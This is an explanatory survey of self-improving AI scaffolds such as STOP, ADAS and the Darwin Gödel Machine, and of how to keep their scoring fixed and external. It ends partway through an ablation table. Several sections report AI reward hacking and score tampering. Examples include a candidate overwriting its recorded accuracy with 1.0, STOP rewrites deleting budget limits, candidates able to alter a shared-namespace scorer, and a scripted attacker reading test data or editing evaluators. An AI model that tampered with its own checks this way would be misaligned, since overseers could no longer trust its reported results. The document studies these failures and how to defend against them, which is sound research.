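# Keeping the scoring function fixed and external in self-improving AI scaffolds

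## Self-improving scaffolds and the parts of a score

A self-improving scaffold is a program that uses a language model to rewrite its own source code. A language model by itself only turns one piece of text into another, so engineers surround it with code that builds the prompts, runs tools such as a file editor or a web search, keeps notes between steps and stops when the job is done. This code is the scaffold, and the model it calls is the base model. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) write the whole agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters, the numbers learned in training, and Σ is the scaffold, which they divide into prompts, memory, tools and control logic.

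Many recent papers call a scaffold a "harness". *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) defines a harness as the system around the model that determines, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call and when execution stops. De Macedo (2026) points out in *What makes a harness a harness* that engineers also use the word for the program that runs a benchmark and grades the results. In a self-improving system, these are the two programs a designer most needs to keep separate.

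A scaffold can rewrite itself without special machinery because its source code is text, which a language model can read and write. The scaffold opens its own file, puts the contents in a prompt asking for a better version, and saves the reply as a new file that can be run in turn. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) started with a simple improver, the part of a scaffold that rewrites programs. It asked a language model for several improved versions of whatever program it received, scored them and returned the best. They then gave the improver its own code as input.

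The idea of self-improving programs predates language models. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from 2003, rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will raise its expected future reward. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that such proofs are out of reach in practice, so current systems run the new version and measure how well it does. STOP (2023), ADAS (Automated Design of Agentic Systems, 2024) and Gödel Agent (2024) began this line of work with models now long superseded, but the same questions apply to later systems. Because a measured score has replaced the proof, an edit that raises the score without improving the program passes as easily as a good one.

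Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, whereas the systems covered here leave θ alone and change the scaffold, Σ. Ren and colleagues describe model updates as slower but more stable, and scaffold updates as faster and easier to reverse, since undoing one can be as simple as restoring an old file. People can also read a scaffold edit line by line. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) keeps the scaffold as a source-code repository partly for that reason, though it notes that inspection does not establish how well the new version will perform. Some projects, such as *SIA* (2026), update both the weights and the scaffold. Scaffold edits alone do not make the base model more capable, which is why Zelikman and colleagues declined to call STOP full recursive self-improvement.

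A scaffold edit changes files, which can include the Python file that computes the reward. A weight update cannot by itself alter that file, because it only changes numbers inside a model. For scoring, this difference matters more than speed.

### One round of improvement

Most of these systems repeat a single cycle. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, describe it as a loop of four steps: suggest an edit, try out the edited version on tasks, judge how it did, and keep whichever version wins. With record-keeping as a step of its own, a round goes like this:

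1. Propose. The improver sends the base model some existing scaffold code, often with logs of earlier failures, and receives an edited version, the candidate.
2. Run. The candidate works through a set of tasks, say 48 programming exercises.
3. Score. The scoring code checks the answers and turns them into a number. If 36 of the 48 are right, the score is 0.75.
4. Record. The system stores the candidate, its score and its logs, often in an archive alongside earlier candidates.
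5. Select. A selection rule reads the stored scores and picks the version to keep or to develop further in the next round.

The program that drives this cycle is the outer loop. In the plainest design people write it and the system cannot edit it.

*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) divides HumanEval+, a set of Python exercises, into three groups. Sixteen problems are used to fit a formula that predicts the value of a proposed edit before it is run. Results on another 48 score the parent scaffolds and determine which four the archive keeps. The last 100 are held out until the search is over. The search returns the scaffold that solves the most of the 48, or the earliest of these if there is a tie, and the paper reports that scaffold's score on the other 100. In twelve runs with GPT-4o, the result was 87.0%, against 84.2% for a stripped-down version that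 relied on the parent's solve rate. The order of the steps is evidently flexible, since here a first selection comes before edits are run, to avoid testing poor ones.

### What a score depends on

The score from step three depends on the candidate and on several things around it. A change to any of those things can change the score, or what follows from it, even if the candidate's ability stays the same.

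The scoring code is the obvious part of a score, and in machine-learning work it is often in the same folder as the code being improved. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) presents a benchmark built around this arrangement. Each task is a folder with a training script and an evaluation script, and in the unprotected condition the agent can edit both.

The test data and answers matter as much as the scoring code. Replacing hard tasks with easy ones raises the score, and copying the answers into the scaffold raises it further, even if that code stays the same.

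Selection usually works from stored numbers, so the records are a weak point even when the scoring code is correct. Wang and colleagues give the example of a mostly harmless scaffold change with two lines that overwrite the overall accuracy with 1.0 before the program saves it. Records also feed later proposals, so a false log can spoil the next rewrite even if no selection rule uses it. Wang and colleagues call the supply of old versions, results and memory to later rounds "propagation", and treat it as a separate function from execution, evaluation, selection and recording.

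Limits on time and model calls affect the score, though they are easy to overlook because they don't look like scoring. A scaffold that gets fifty attempts at each problem will usually solve more than the same scaffold with five. If a candidate can raise its own limits, its score is no longer comparable with its parent's.

The selection rule determines which revisions are kept based on their scores. It isn't part of any single score, but its effect can be large. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of self-improving robots, reports an experiment in which one agent revised a robot agent's scaffold. Accepting every revision made the robot agent worse within a few rounds. A rule that made each new version compete with the current best raised success on held-out simulated tasks from 51% to 67%. A system that could loosen such a rule could seriously harm its own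 performance even if every recorded score were correct.

Each of these parts can be inside or outside the editable code (the files or functions the system can change), independently of the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for instance, edits its own coding agent but cannot edit the code that maintains the archive or chooses parents. A file that the system can change counts as editable even if the prompt tells the model to leave it alone.

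### Fixed, external, hidden and valid

People who describe a score as "safe" or "objective" may have any of four properties in mind. They come apart easily.

| Property | Meaning | A score that has it and lacks another |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | The score does not change during the run | The scoring file sits in the editable code, and no candidate happens to touch it: fixed, not external |
| External | Everything that computes the score lies outside the editable code | The researchers switch to harder tasks halfway through: external, not fixed |
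| Hidden | The system cannot read the scoring code or the answers | The system can overwrite an answer file that it has no permission to open: hidden, not external |
| Valid | A higher score means more of what people want | A good exam whose grading script anyone can read: valid, not hidden |

STOP used a fixed score and deliberately gave the improver a description of it that included the essential parts of its source code. That is a mistake for some tasks but not others, depending on what a reader could do with the code.

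Keeping the evaluator external does not by itself hide the test data. Atinafu and Cohen tested this with a scripted attacker, a program written to cheat in every way the setup allowed. In one condition, they scored each episode with an untouched copy of the evaluation code kept outside the workspace but left the test data readable during training. The attacker could no longer alter the score through the evaluator, but it still accessed the test data in all 120 episodes with each of two small language models. When they blocked the test data and left the evaluator editable, the attacker could not access the test data but did alter the score through the evaluator. Only the two protections together stopped both. Because the attacker was a script, these results show which routes were open but don't measure how often a model would take one unprompted.

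An engineer can settle the other three properties by looking at files, permissions and logs, but validity concerns what the score means, and no permission setting can secure it. The robotics review describes a simulated study of 123 rounds of skill revision in which the accepted changes kept passing their tests but the target task never succeeded, partly because the agent had been optimizing for the evaluator's errors. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that, in the extreme case, every update in a chain can raise the score the system can compute while lowering the true score. The proof does not imply that such chains are common.

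A score can also start out valid and lose some of its validity through use. Suppose 50 candidates are equally good, and each solves any given problem with probability 0.8, independently of the rest. On 48 problems, their scores will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points, and the best of the 50 will typically solve 44, or 92%. If the selection rule picks that candidate, it will solve only about 80% of fresh problems. The reported gain of twelve points is due to luck, and it can occur without anyone editing the scorer or reading the answers.

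Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, therefore separate the development signal, which guides choices during the search, from an audit, which checks the result and has not influenced those choices. They ask for the grader to be independent as well as the tasks, because if the same kind of judge guides the search and marks the held-out test, the test can inherit that judge's errors. They found that, of 90 studies that described their own systems as recursive self-improvement, 60% reported results on tasks not used in selection. For the other 40%, readers cannot easily tell how much of the gain would carry over to new tasks.

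### Reward hacking and tampering

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, where optimizing an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a stand-in unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is very demanding. If every possible randomized strategy is allowed, two reward functions that rank strategies differently can satisfy it only when one of them is constant, and a constant score can't guide anything. Practical systems restrict what a candidate can do, so the theorem doesn't rule out a useful unhackable score for them, but it does suggest that slightly improving a score will seldom remove the problem entirely.

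Tampering is changing the scoring code, its data, its records or its limits so that the reported result no longer means what it should. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analysed an early version of this problem, in which an agent has an incentive to alter the source code or output of the program that computes its reward.

Suppose a scaffold answers multiple-choice questions on a test where the right answer is C 70% of the time. A candidate that always answers C scores 0.7 without using the questions at all. This is reward hacking, and it leaves every part of the score intact. A second candidate tampers with the score by including the two lines from Wang and colleagues' illustration, and records an accuracy of 1.0. Shuffling the answer options would fix only the reward hacking, and moving the results file out of the candidate's reach would fix only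 the tampering.

Sources differ on how the two terms relate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) treats reward hacking as the broad term and divides it into reward gaming, which exploits a badly specified score, and reward tampering, which interferes with the process that computes it. It concludes that gaming calls for a more accurate score and tampering for stronger protection of the software and hardware that produce the score. Some cases are close to the boundary between the two. The robotics review contrasts a robot that moves a camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view with one that edits the program that checks the grasp. Both cases fit the definition of tampering given above, because moving the camera, though an ordinary action for a robot, corrupts the data on which the score depends.

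Neither term requires intent. Wang and colleagues label an edit by comparing the code and records before and after it, whether or not the edit helped the candidate. By that standard, a rewrite that accidentally and silently drops half the test results is tampering even if the score falls.

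## Writing the score: utility and meta-utility in STOP

Scoring a program that solves puzzles only requires running it and counting the right answers. An improver is harder to score because it produces other programs and is only as good as they are. STOP therefore scores an improver by running it on ordinary tasks, scoring the programs it produces and averaging the results.

### Utility and meta-utility

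Zelikman and colleagues define a task as a pair (u, s). The utility u takes the text of a program and returns a number, where higher is better. The starting solution s is the text of a first program for the task, often a poor one. An improver I takes the utility, the starting solution and a language model L, and returns a new solution:

s′ = I(u, s, L)

Ideally u(s′) is much higher than u(s), but the definition doesn't require it, so a program that returns s unchanged still counts as an improver.

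What people want from an improver is a high expected score on any task it might meet, which the paper writes as ū(I). Nobody can compute that directly, so STOP averages over a finite set D of training tasks. This average is the meta-utility:

û(I) = the average of u(I(u, s, L)) over the tasks (u, s) in D

Suppose D holds five tasks and one round has produced two candidate improvers, A and B. STOP runs both on every task and scores the programs they return. With invented numbers:

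| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Meta-utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improver A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Improver B | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

B has the higher average, so the system keeps B, even though A did better on tasks 2 and 4. A designer who cared most about the worst case could use the minimum instead of the average, and A would then win, 0.58 to 0.40.

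Averaging also requires all the tasks to share a scale. In the first version of the paper, Zelikman and colleagues reported results on one test task, Maxcut, as raw totals of 587.2 and 742.7. If D contained a task like that and four tasks scored from 0 to 1, that one task would almost entirely determine the meta-utility. Maxcut was never a training task, so this did no harm. In the final version, they give percentages and ask for bounded utilities.

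How far can the average over D stray from ū? In an appendix, Zelikman and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the two differ by less than ε for every improver of up to l characters at once, where

ε = √[(l · ln a + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here a is the number of characters in the alphabet and n is the number of independent training tasks. Because the bound covers all programs of that length, it holds however the search chooses one. But it is very loose. For improvers of up to 2,000 characters in a 100-character alphabet, getting ε down to 0.1 with 95% confidence takes about 920,000 tasks. The main experiment used five copies of one task, so the theorem gives no practical support for its results, which depend on the held-out test instead.

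### The algorithm line by line

In slightly simplified notation, the whole of STOP is:

```
1  for t = 1 to T:
2      I_t = I_{t-1}(û, I_{t-1}, L)
3  return I_T

4  function û(I):
5      total = 0
6      for each (u, s) in D:
7          s' = I(u, s, L)
8          total = total + u(s')
9      return total / |D|
```

Lines 4 to 9 compute the meta-utility. Line 6 goes through the training tasks, line 7 runs the improver on each one to get a new program, line 8 adds that program's score to the total, and line 9 divides by the number of tasks.

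The self-improvement happens in line 2, which makes the same call as s′ = I(u, s, L) but with the meta-utility û in place of u and the improver's own source code, I_{t−1}, in place of s. The improver needs no special instructions for this, because it treats its own code like any other program and scores the model's replies with whatever function it has received. That function is now û, so scoring a single reply means running lines 4 to 9 in full.

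This means the method uses many language model calls. The paper's printed description of û lets an improver call it at most 37 times. Each call runs a candidate five times, and each run can call the language model up to six times, with up to six replies per call. For the main experiment, Zelikman and colleagues put the number of GPT-4 calls at about 3,000 per round.

Lines 1 and 3 make up the outer loop. It runs T times, where people choose T in advance, and returns the last improver even if an earlier one was better.

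The meta-utility û measures skill at improving task programs, while line 2 needs skill at improving improvers. Zelikman and colleagues assume that the first is a reasonable guide to the second, and they list this indirectness among STOP's limitations. The assumption failed in their experiments with GPT-3.5, where some improvers replaced strings at random, with a low probability for each line. Short task solutions often survived this, but the improver's own longer code did not.

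Later research found a similar gap. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the 2025 research on the Huxley-Gödel Machine identified a mismatch between an agent's benchmark performance and its potential for self-improvement. The system evaluates an agent by its descendants' performance as well as its own.

Defining skill at improving improvers directly looks circular, since the definition would already need a score for improvers. The STOP appendix avoids this with a weighted coin flip. On heads, the program works on an ordinary task and receives that task's score. On tails, it first produces an improved version of itself, and another flip decides what that version does. If heads has probability λ, the process takes 1/λ steps on average, so it ends and the score is well defined. Zelikman and colleagues note that this score takes more computation to evaluate, and the experiments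 used the simpler û.

### The selection rule is inside the improver

STOP starts from a seed improver, about twenty lines of human-written Python. The improver's last step uses Python's `max` function to return whichever of the model's new versions scores highest on the utility function.

STOP's utility function is outside the editable code, but the line that calls it and picks the winning version is part of the program that STOP rewrites. From the first round, STOP can therefore change how it chooses between versions, even though the utility function is fixed.

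The seed's `max` also compares only the new versions with each other. In the example above, if the improver that produced A and B has a meta-utility of 0.70, B still replaces it with a score of 0.65, because the old improver is not on the list. Line 2 accepts whatever the improver returns, and the outer loop never compares I_t with I_{t−1}. An earlier version of the seed treated the starting solution as if it had scored zero, so it kept the old program only when every new one failed completely.

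GPT-4 later rewrote this rule, sometimes improving it. One improver from a ten-round run scores the solution it receives, puts it on a list of the best three, and admits a new candidate only if it beats an entry on that list. This adds a safeguard the seed lacked, because the improver cannot return a program that scored lower than the one it started with. Another proposal used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes deliberately accepts a worse candidate to escape a dead end. That improver could return a program with a lower score than one it had already found.

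In the appendix, Zelikman and colleagues consider an improver that returns itself when asked to improve itself. They observe that it could just as well be a minimizer, because only the seed makes the framework prefer high scores to low ones. The search can change the line of code that sets this preference.

Rewriting the improver can also change how much luck affects which candidate is chosen. Under the printed limits, the seed improver makes one call for six candidates, but a later improver can use all six calls and score 36. Chen and colleagues show that the gain from luck alone grows with the number of candidates scored. If the noise is normally distributed, the highest-scoring of six equally good candidates will score on average about 1.3 standard deviations above its true value, and the highest-scoring of 36 about 2.1.

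Leaving the utility out of the text being revised also protects it less than keeping it out of a running candidate's reach. In the printed description, û executes each candidate with Python's `exec` command in the same namespace as the scoring code, so a candidate could in principle redefine a name that the scoring code uses. For most experiments, the researchers replaced `exec` with their own small function, which helped with debugging and blocked some unwanted libraries.

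### A function to call and a description to read

STOP gives the improver the utility in two forms. One is a function that the improver calls to score its candidates. The other is a text description containing the essential parts of the scoring code. This description goes into the prompt so that the model can aim at the goal instead of proposing changes blindly and relying on selection alone.

The meta-utility description shows the model that û averages over tasks but deliberately leaves the tasks out. Zelikman and colleagues call this a "grey-box" description. Hiding the training problems makes it harder for the model to write an improver that suits only those problems. During self-improvement, the prompt contains placeholders where a task and its solution would go.

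The description also includes the budget limits, such as the maximum running time and number of calls. The researchers first put these limits in the seed improver's prompt. But that prompt is part of the improver's source code, so later rounds of rewriting removed the limits and led to attempts at reward hacking. The researchers then moved the limits into the utility, where the improver's rewrites could not delete them. Zelikman and colleagues note that the model may be less likely to take the limits into account now that they are separate from the code it is editing.

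The STOP paper also reports that non-trivial improvements were less frequent when the utility was described in plain English, without source code. It gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. A likely reason for the difference is that code specifies details such as input formats, time limits and partial credit, which a short English summary tends to leave out.

The description can differ from the real scoring code. The researchers usually removed logging code and random seeds, and they showed the model a simplified version of the timeout. Some mismatches look accidental. In the printed description for one test task, a version of the quadratic assignment problem, the opening comment gives a limit of 500 milliseconds, but the code below it stops the program after 10 milliseconds. The same code adds the running time to a score where higher is better, so slower programs gain a tiny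 amount. Mistakes in scoring code can have much larger effects. An early utility for the main task returned an "accuracy" of over 1000%. Anyone who shows a model the scoring code should assume that the model can find the mistakes in it.

### Results on one task

The main experiment used a puzzle called learning parity with noise. Each example is a string of ten bits with a label. A hidden rule selects some of the positions, and the label records whether the number of ones in those positions is odd or even. A small share of the training labels are wrong. The program receives 100 labelled strings and predicts the labels of 20 new ones, so guessing gets about 50% right. Zelikman and colleagues chose this puzzle because it is difficult, quick to test, and has solutions that are harder to find online than those to better-known problems.

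The utility of a program was its average accuracy over 20 instances of the puzzle. The training set D contained five identical copies of this task, so the meta-utility averaged out some of the randomness in the model's replies but did not test an improver on different kinds of problem. The reported results come from 50 further instances that the search had not used.

With GPT-4, the seed improver started at 61%, and the mean held-out score over five independent runs rose through three rounds of self-improvement. STOP does not compare new improvers with old ones, so the score in a single run need not rise steadily, as Zelikman and colleagues warn.

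The STOP paper also reports two simple alternatives, with ten runs of each. Asking for one improved version, without using the utility, gave 57.7%, or 49.6% counting the attempts that ended in an error. A greedy improver, which repeatedly continues from the best version so far until the budget runs out, reached 64.2%. The greedy improver is the more demanding comparison because it shows that a fixed, hand-written program can gain about three points over the seed just by using more of the budget. The paper gives both figures for reference and bases its main claim on the comparison with the seed. More recently, a comparison cited in *Dalek* (2026) found that, at equal budgets, automatic scaffold rewriting does not consistently beat using more computation on each problem.

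Weaker models made their improvers worse. With GPT-3.5, the seed started higher, at 65%, but the mean then fell, and only 12% of 25 runs gained at least 3%. When most proposals were harmful, the search could select an improver that accidentally returned its input unchanged, since such an improver can outscore the harmful ones. Given its own code, it returns that unchanged too, so progress stops permanently. With Mixtral, an open-weight model, the decline was more gradual, partly because most of its edits were harmless changes to prompts, comments and caching.

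GPT-4 started with a lower score mainly because its more ambitious programs, such as a neural network trained for a thousand rounds, exceeded the utility's time limit. The limit thus made the more capable model look worse at the start.

STOP's meta-utility gives every improver the same starting solutions and the same budget, so comparing û for the first and last improvers is a fair test of the improvers. In most self-improving systems, the later improver also works on a better starting program, so nobody can tell which of the two produced the gain. Chen and colleagues found that, of 26 studies claiming a better improver, only four, including STOP, compared an earlier and a later one from identical starting points at a matched budget. They coded STOP's result as "mixed", which fits its scores rising with one model and falling with two others. They also describe a later system, MetaRSI, that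 passed a similar test. Starting from two copies of the same system, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9.

### Transfer to other tasks

Zelikman and colleagues tested whether an improver had learned more than tricks for parity puzzles. They took one of the better improvers from the parity experiment, after four rounds, and ran it unchanged on five new tasks.

| Task | Starting solution | With the seed improver | With the improver from round four | Gain over the seed, in points |
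|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 0% | 21.2% | 75.1% | 53.9 |
| Parity without noise | 50.0% | 59.3% | 81.7% | 22.4 |
| Maxcut | 0% | 58.7% | 74.2% | 15.5 |
| String Grid Distance | 43.9% | 44.3% | 56.7% | 12.4 |
| Modified quadratic assignment | 20.4% | 20.6% | 22.1% | 1.5 |

The later improver beat the seed on all five tasks. The largest gain was on 3SAT, where a program looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. On Maxcut, a program splits a network's points into two groups to maximize the total weight of the links between the groups.

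The 3SAT figures depend heavily on how the utility scores failure. According to its printed description, the utility tests a program on 100 formulas, allows 10 milliseconds for each, and returns zero for the whole test if any formula exceeds the limit or causes an error. The starting solution is a sensible random search, yet it scored 0%, quite possibly because of this rule. Some of the jump from 21.2% to 75.1% may therefore come from programs finishing in time rather than from better solving.

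The table is good evidence that the improver's methods were not specific to one puzzle. It is weaker evidence about STOP as a whole, since it covers a single improver that the researchers picked for doing well and reports no variation between runs. All the tasks are small algorithmic problems with quick automatic scoring, which STOP needs because it calls the utility often.

### A score with several parts

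In STOP, speed enters the score as a cut-off: a program that takes too long gets nothing. A designer can instead make time and money part of the score. Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison (2025), in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent*, did this for an agent that edits its own Python code. Their utility is

U = 0.5 · p_score + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, p_cost / $10)) + 0.25 · (1 − min(1, p_time / 300 s))

where p_score is the benchmark result from 0 to 1, p_cost is the cost in dollars and p_time is the running time. The system stops an agent after 300 seconds and then halves its utility, which leaves some credit for unfinished work.

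The weights determine how money, time and benchmark score trade off against each other. Spending one more dollar lowers the utility by 0.025, as does taking 30 seconds longer or scoring five percentage points lower on the benchmark. An agent that becomes a minute faster can therefore score ten percentage points lower and keep the same utility.

The formula gives a score of 0.5 both to an agent that quits at once, having spent almost nothing and solved nothing, and to one that solves everything but uses the full $10 and nearly all of the 300 seconds. If the second agent runs out of time, its score drops to 0.25. Multiplying the benchmark result by the other terms, instead of adding them, would remove the reward for quitting.

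The agents in the published run did not drift that way. Over 15 rounds, the average cost per problem fell from $1.91 to $1.70 and the average time from 130 to 115 seconds. If we apply the formula to these averages, with equal weight for the four benchmarks and no timeouts, the cost and time terms together rose by about 0.02 and the benchmark term by about 0.07.

Robeyns and colleagues use the utility only to choose which agent makes the next edit and which version it starts from. Their loop picks the best agent in the whole archive, so a bad revision does not automatically take over as it can in STOP. This mattered in round 13, when the score on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, fell from 44% to 27%. In round 14 it reached 53%. However, the scoring was less clearly separate from the agent, because two of the four benchmarks were defined inside the agent's own codebase,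 and the agent had curated them when the researchers prompted it to.

The score on SWE-Bench Verified rose from 17% to 53% in the best round, and the final round scored 51%. These figures come from the same 50 questions that guided the selection. With so few questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about seven points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole rise, though picking the best round overstates it somewhat. A more important qualification, which Robeyns and colleagues acknowledge, is that the five-minute limit probably held down the early scores and much of the initial gain came from faster file editing and lower costs. Under a longer limit, the same edits might have raised the score much less.

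They also suggest adding safety evaluations to the benchmark set, to check each agent before it makes the next edit. In a weighted sum, greater speed could offset a worse safety result, so the check would work better as a condition every agent must meet than as another term in the formula.

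## Scoring from a fixed outer loop: ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine

ADAS and the Darwin Gödel Machine leave scoring and selection to an outer loop that people write. STOP, by contrast, lets its improver rewrite the rule that picks a winner, and the Self-Improving Coding Agent stores two of its benchmarks in the codebase it edits. In ADAS, one fixed agent writes other agents, while in the Darwin Gödel Machine the agents rewrite themselves.

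### Meta Agent Search

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) divides the automatic design of agents into three components. The search space is the set of agents the method can express, the search algorithm selects which to try next, and the evaluation function scores each one for accuracy, cost, speed, safety or anything else the designer cares about. Most earlier methods searched over prompts alone. Hu and colleagues search over Python code, so a candidate can combine prompts, tools and control logic in any way a program can.

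Their algorithm, Meta Agent Search, uses a language model as a "meta agent" that designs other agents. It receives a framework of fewer than 100 lines, which handles model calls and prompt formatting, and writes a single function called `forward`. This function takes a task and returns an answer. A minimal one looks like this:

```
def forward(self, taskInfo):
    solver = FM_Module(['thinking', 'answer'], 'Solver')
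    thinking, answer = solver([taskInfo], 'Reason first, then answer.')
    return answer
```

The search then goes as follows:

1. The researchers fill an archive with hand-designed agents and their scores. This step is optional.
2. The meta agent reads the archive, describes a new idea and writes a `forward` function for it.
3. It reviews its own draft twice, looking for bugs and checking that the design is new.
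4. The outer loop runs the function on validation data, the questions set aside for the search, and computes a score. If the code crashes, the meta agent sees the error message and tries again, up to five times.
5. The loop adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the next round begins.

The loop triggers repairs only when an agent crashes, not when it scores low, and it archives every finished agent regardless of score. Scores affect the search only through the meta agent, which reads them in the archive and has instructions to maximize them.

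The meta agent never rewrites itself, so the published system is not recursive. Its prompt and code stay the same in every round, and only the archive it reads grows. Hu and colleagues point out that the meta agent is an agent too, so the same method could in principle improve it. They call this "higher-order ADAS" and leave it for future work.

It is less clear whether a candidate could reach the scoring code while running. Hu and colleagues ran all generated code in containers and inspected it by hand for harmful behavior. A container protects the researchers' computer, but it does not separate the candidate from other programs in the same container. The paper does not specify where the scoring took place. The framework makes `forward` a method of one of its own classes, and the meta agent's prompt describes the agent's code as "part of the entire project", so the candidate and the scorer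 probably shared a Python process. If they did, a candidate could have altered the scorer in memory, as in STOP. Hu and colleagues do not report any candidate doing this.

### What the search found

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the meta agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 to run the agents it designed. They ran 25 rounds on ARC, a set of puzzles that involve inferring the rule that turns one colored grid into another, and 30 rounds on each of four other benchmarks.

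| Benchmark | Validation questions | Test questions | Best hand-designed agent | Meta Agent Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM (school mathematics in several languages) | 128 | 800 | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| DROP (reading comprehension, F1 score out of 100) | 128 | 800 | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 128 | 800 | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32 | 166 | 31.6% | 34.6% |
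| ARC (small grids only) | 20 | 60 | 8.0% | 13.7% |

The gains on MGSM and DROP are far larger than the margin of error. On MMLU and GPQA, the 95% intervals, about three points either side, overlap. The ARC figure is probably a little high, since Hu and colleagues chose the three best agents by scoring every discovered agent on the same 60 test questions used to evaluate them. Those agents kept their advantage with other models. With Claude Sonnet, the best of the three reached 48.3%, against 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent.

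Early evidence on how much the archive contributed was mixed. On MGSM, a search that started with an empty archive reached 67.5%, compared with 53.4% for the standard version, but the standard version did better on DROP, MMLU and GPQA.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (El, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2025) tested this more directly, with three runs of each condition. The meta agent received all earlier designs in one condition, as in ADAS, only the seven hand-made agents in another, and the seven best agents so far in a third. On the MGSM test questions, the chosen agents scored 41.2%, 51.8% and 53.5% respectively, and the best hand-made agent scored 38.4%. Averaged over four benchmarks, giving it only the hand-made agents did about as well as giving it the best seven (55.9 against 55.2), and both beat giving it all earlier designs (52.2).

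Most of the benefit in these runs therefore came from writing many agents and keeping the one with the highest score. That makes the evaluation function more important, because it determines which agent is kept. It also means that an agent can be chosen partly by luck. On MMLU, the agents selected in the third meta agent's search scored 76.6% on the questions used to choose them and 65.8% on held-out questions, though some of that drop could come from the held-out questions being harder.

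El and colleagues also asked when a designed agent repays the cost of finding it. On DROP and MMLU, agents designed by the meta agent that ignored earlier designs did so after about 15,000 questions. In every other case, the gain didn't cover the cost, however many questions the agent answered.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

Zhang and colleagues removed the separate meta agent. Their system starts with one coding agent, a Python repository built around a language model, with one tool for running shell commands and another for viewing and editing files. The agent solves programming tasks and edits its own repository, including its prompts, tools and workflow.

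In each round, the outer loop picks a parent from the archive. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and describes one general improvement as a feature request. The parent implements the request in its own code, which produces a child. The loop tests the child and archives it if it still runs and can still edit code.

To choose parents, the loop gives each agent a weight that depends on its score α, from 0 to 1, and on n, the number of its children that can still edit code:

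weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

An agent's chance of selection is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. The first factor favors high scores and the second favors agents with few children. A childless agent that scores 50% has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of one that scores 20%. Once the stronger agent has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, and the two are about equally likely to be picked. Every agent keeps some chance of selection except those with a perfect score, which the loop excludes.

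This lets weak agents still produce descendants. The best SWE-bench agent has two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents, and a rule that accepted only improvements would have discarded both.

To save resources, the loop tests promising agents on more tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a new agent first gets 10 tasks, mainly to check that it can still edit code. If it passes, it gets 50 more. An agent that then solves over 40% of the 60 and ranks among the top two in the archive gets another 140, for a total of 200. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in six programming languages, an agent needs over 40% on the first 10 tasks to get another 50, and the search tests no agent on more than 60.

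Staged testing saves money, but scores from different stages are not quite comparable because each stage adds tasks from a different mix of projects. The first 10 SWE-bench tasks all come from Django, a web framework. The next 50 are split evenly between Django and Sphinx, a documentation tool, and the last 140 come from Django and Astropy, an astronomy library. Scores from fewer tasks are also noisier. A 40% score has a standard error of about 6 percentage points on 60 tasks and about 3.5 on 200.

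### Results and ablations

Over 80 rounds, each producing one new agent, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet powering the agents throughout. With the same model and on the same 200 tasks, the best open-source agent designed by people and checked by the benchmark's maintainers scored 51.0%. The agents' improvements were ordinary engineering. For example, they replaced a tool that overwrote whole files with one that changes a single passage, and they began to write several solutions and choose among them.

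On the Polyglot tasks that guided the search, the first agent scored 14.0% and the best agent scored 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran both agents on the full benchmark, where the first scored 14.2% and the best scored 30.7%. The first agent's score barely changed, so the search tasks were no easier for it. The best agent's seven-point drop probably occurred because it was chosen for its high score on a small test, which tends to inflate the winner's score. The full-benchmark results are the better estimate, and they still show that the best agent scored more than twice as high as the first.

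There was no such check on further SWE-bench tasks, so the SWE-bench figure may also be a few points high. But the best agent evolved on SWE-bench also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which its search had never used. That is almost as high as the score of the agent evolved on Polyglot, which suggests that most of the improvement was general. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, with the agent evolved on Polyglot raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%.

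Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, which are versions of the system with one part removed or replaced. One version keeps the editor fixed, as ADAS does. The full system creates a child with `parent.modify(parent)`. This version uses `first_agent.modify(parent)`, so the first agent writes every edit and never gets better at writing them. The benchmarks stay the same, so the comparison measures what self-editing adds. Another version has no archive and always builds on the latest working agent. A third always builds on the agent with the highest score, as the Self-Improving Coding Agent does.

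| Version | Who makes the edit | Where the edit starts | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | The parent | An agent sampled from the archive | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Frozen editor | The first agent | An agent sampled from the archive | 39.0% | 28.0% |
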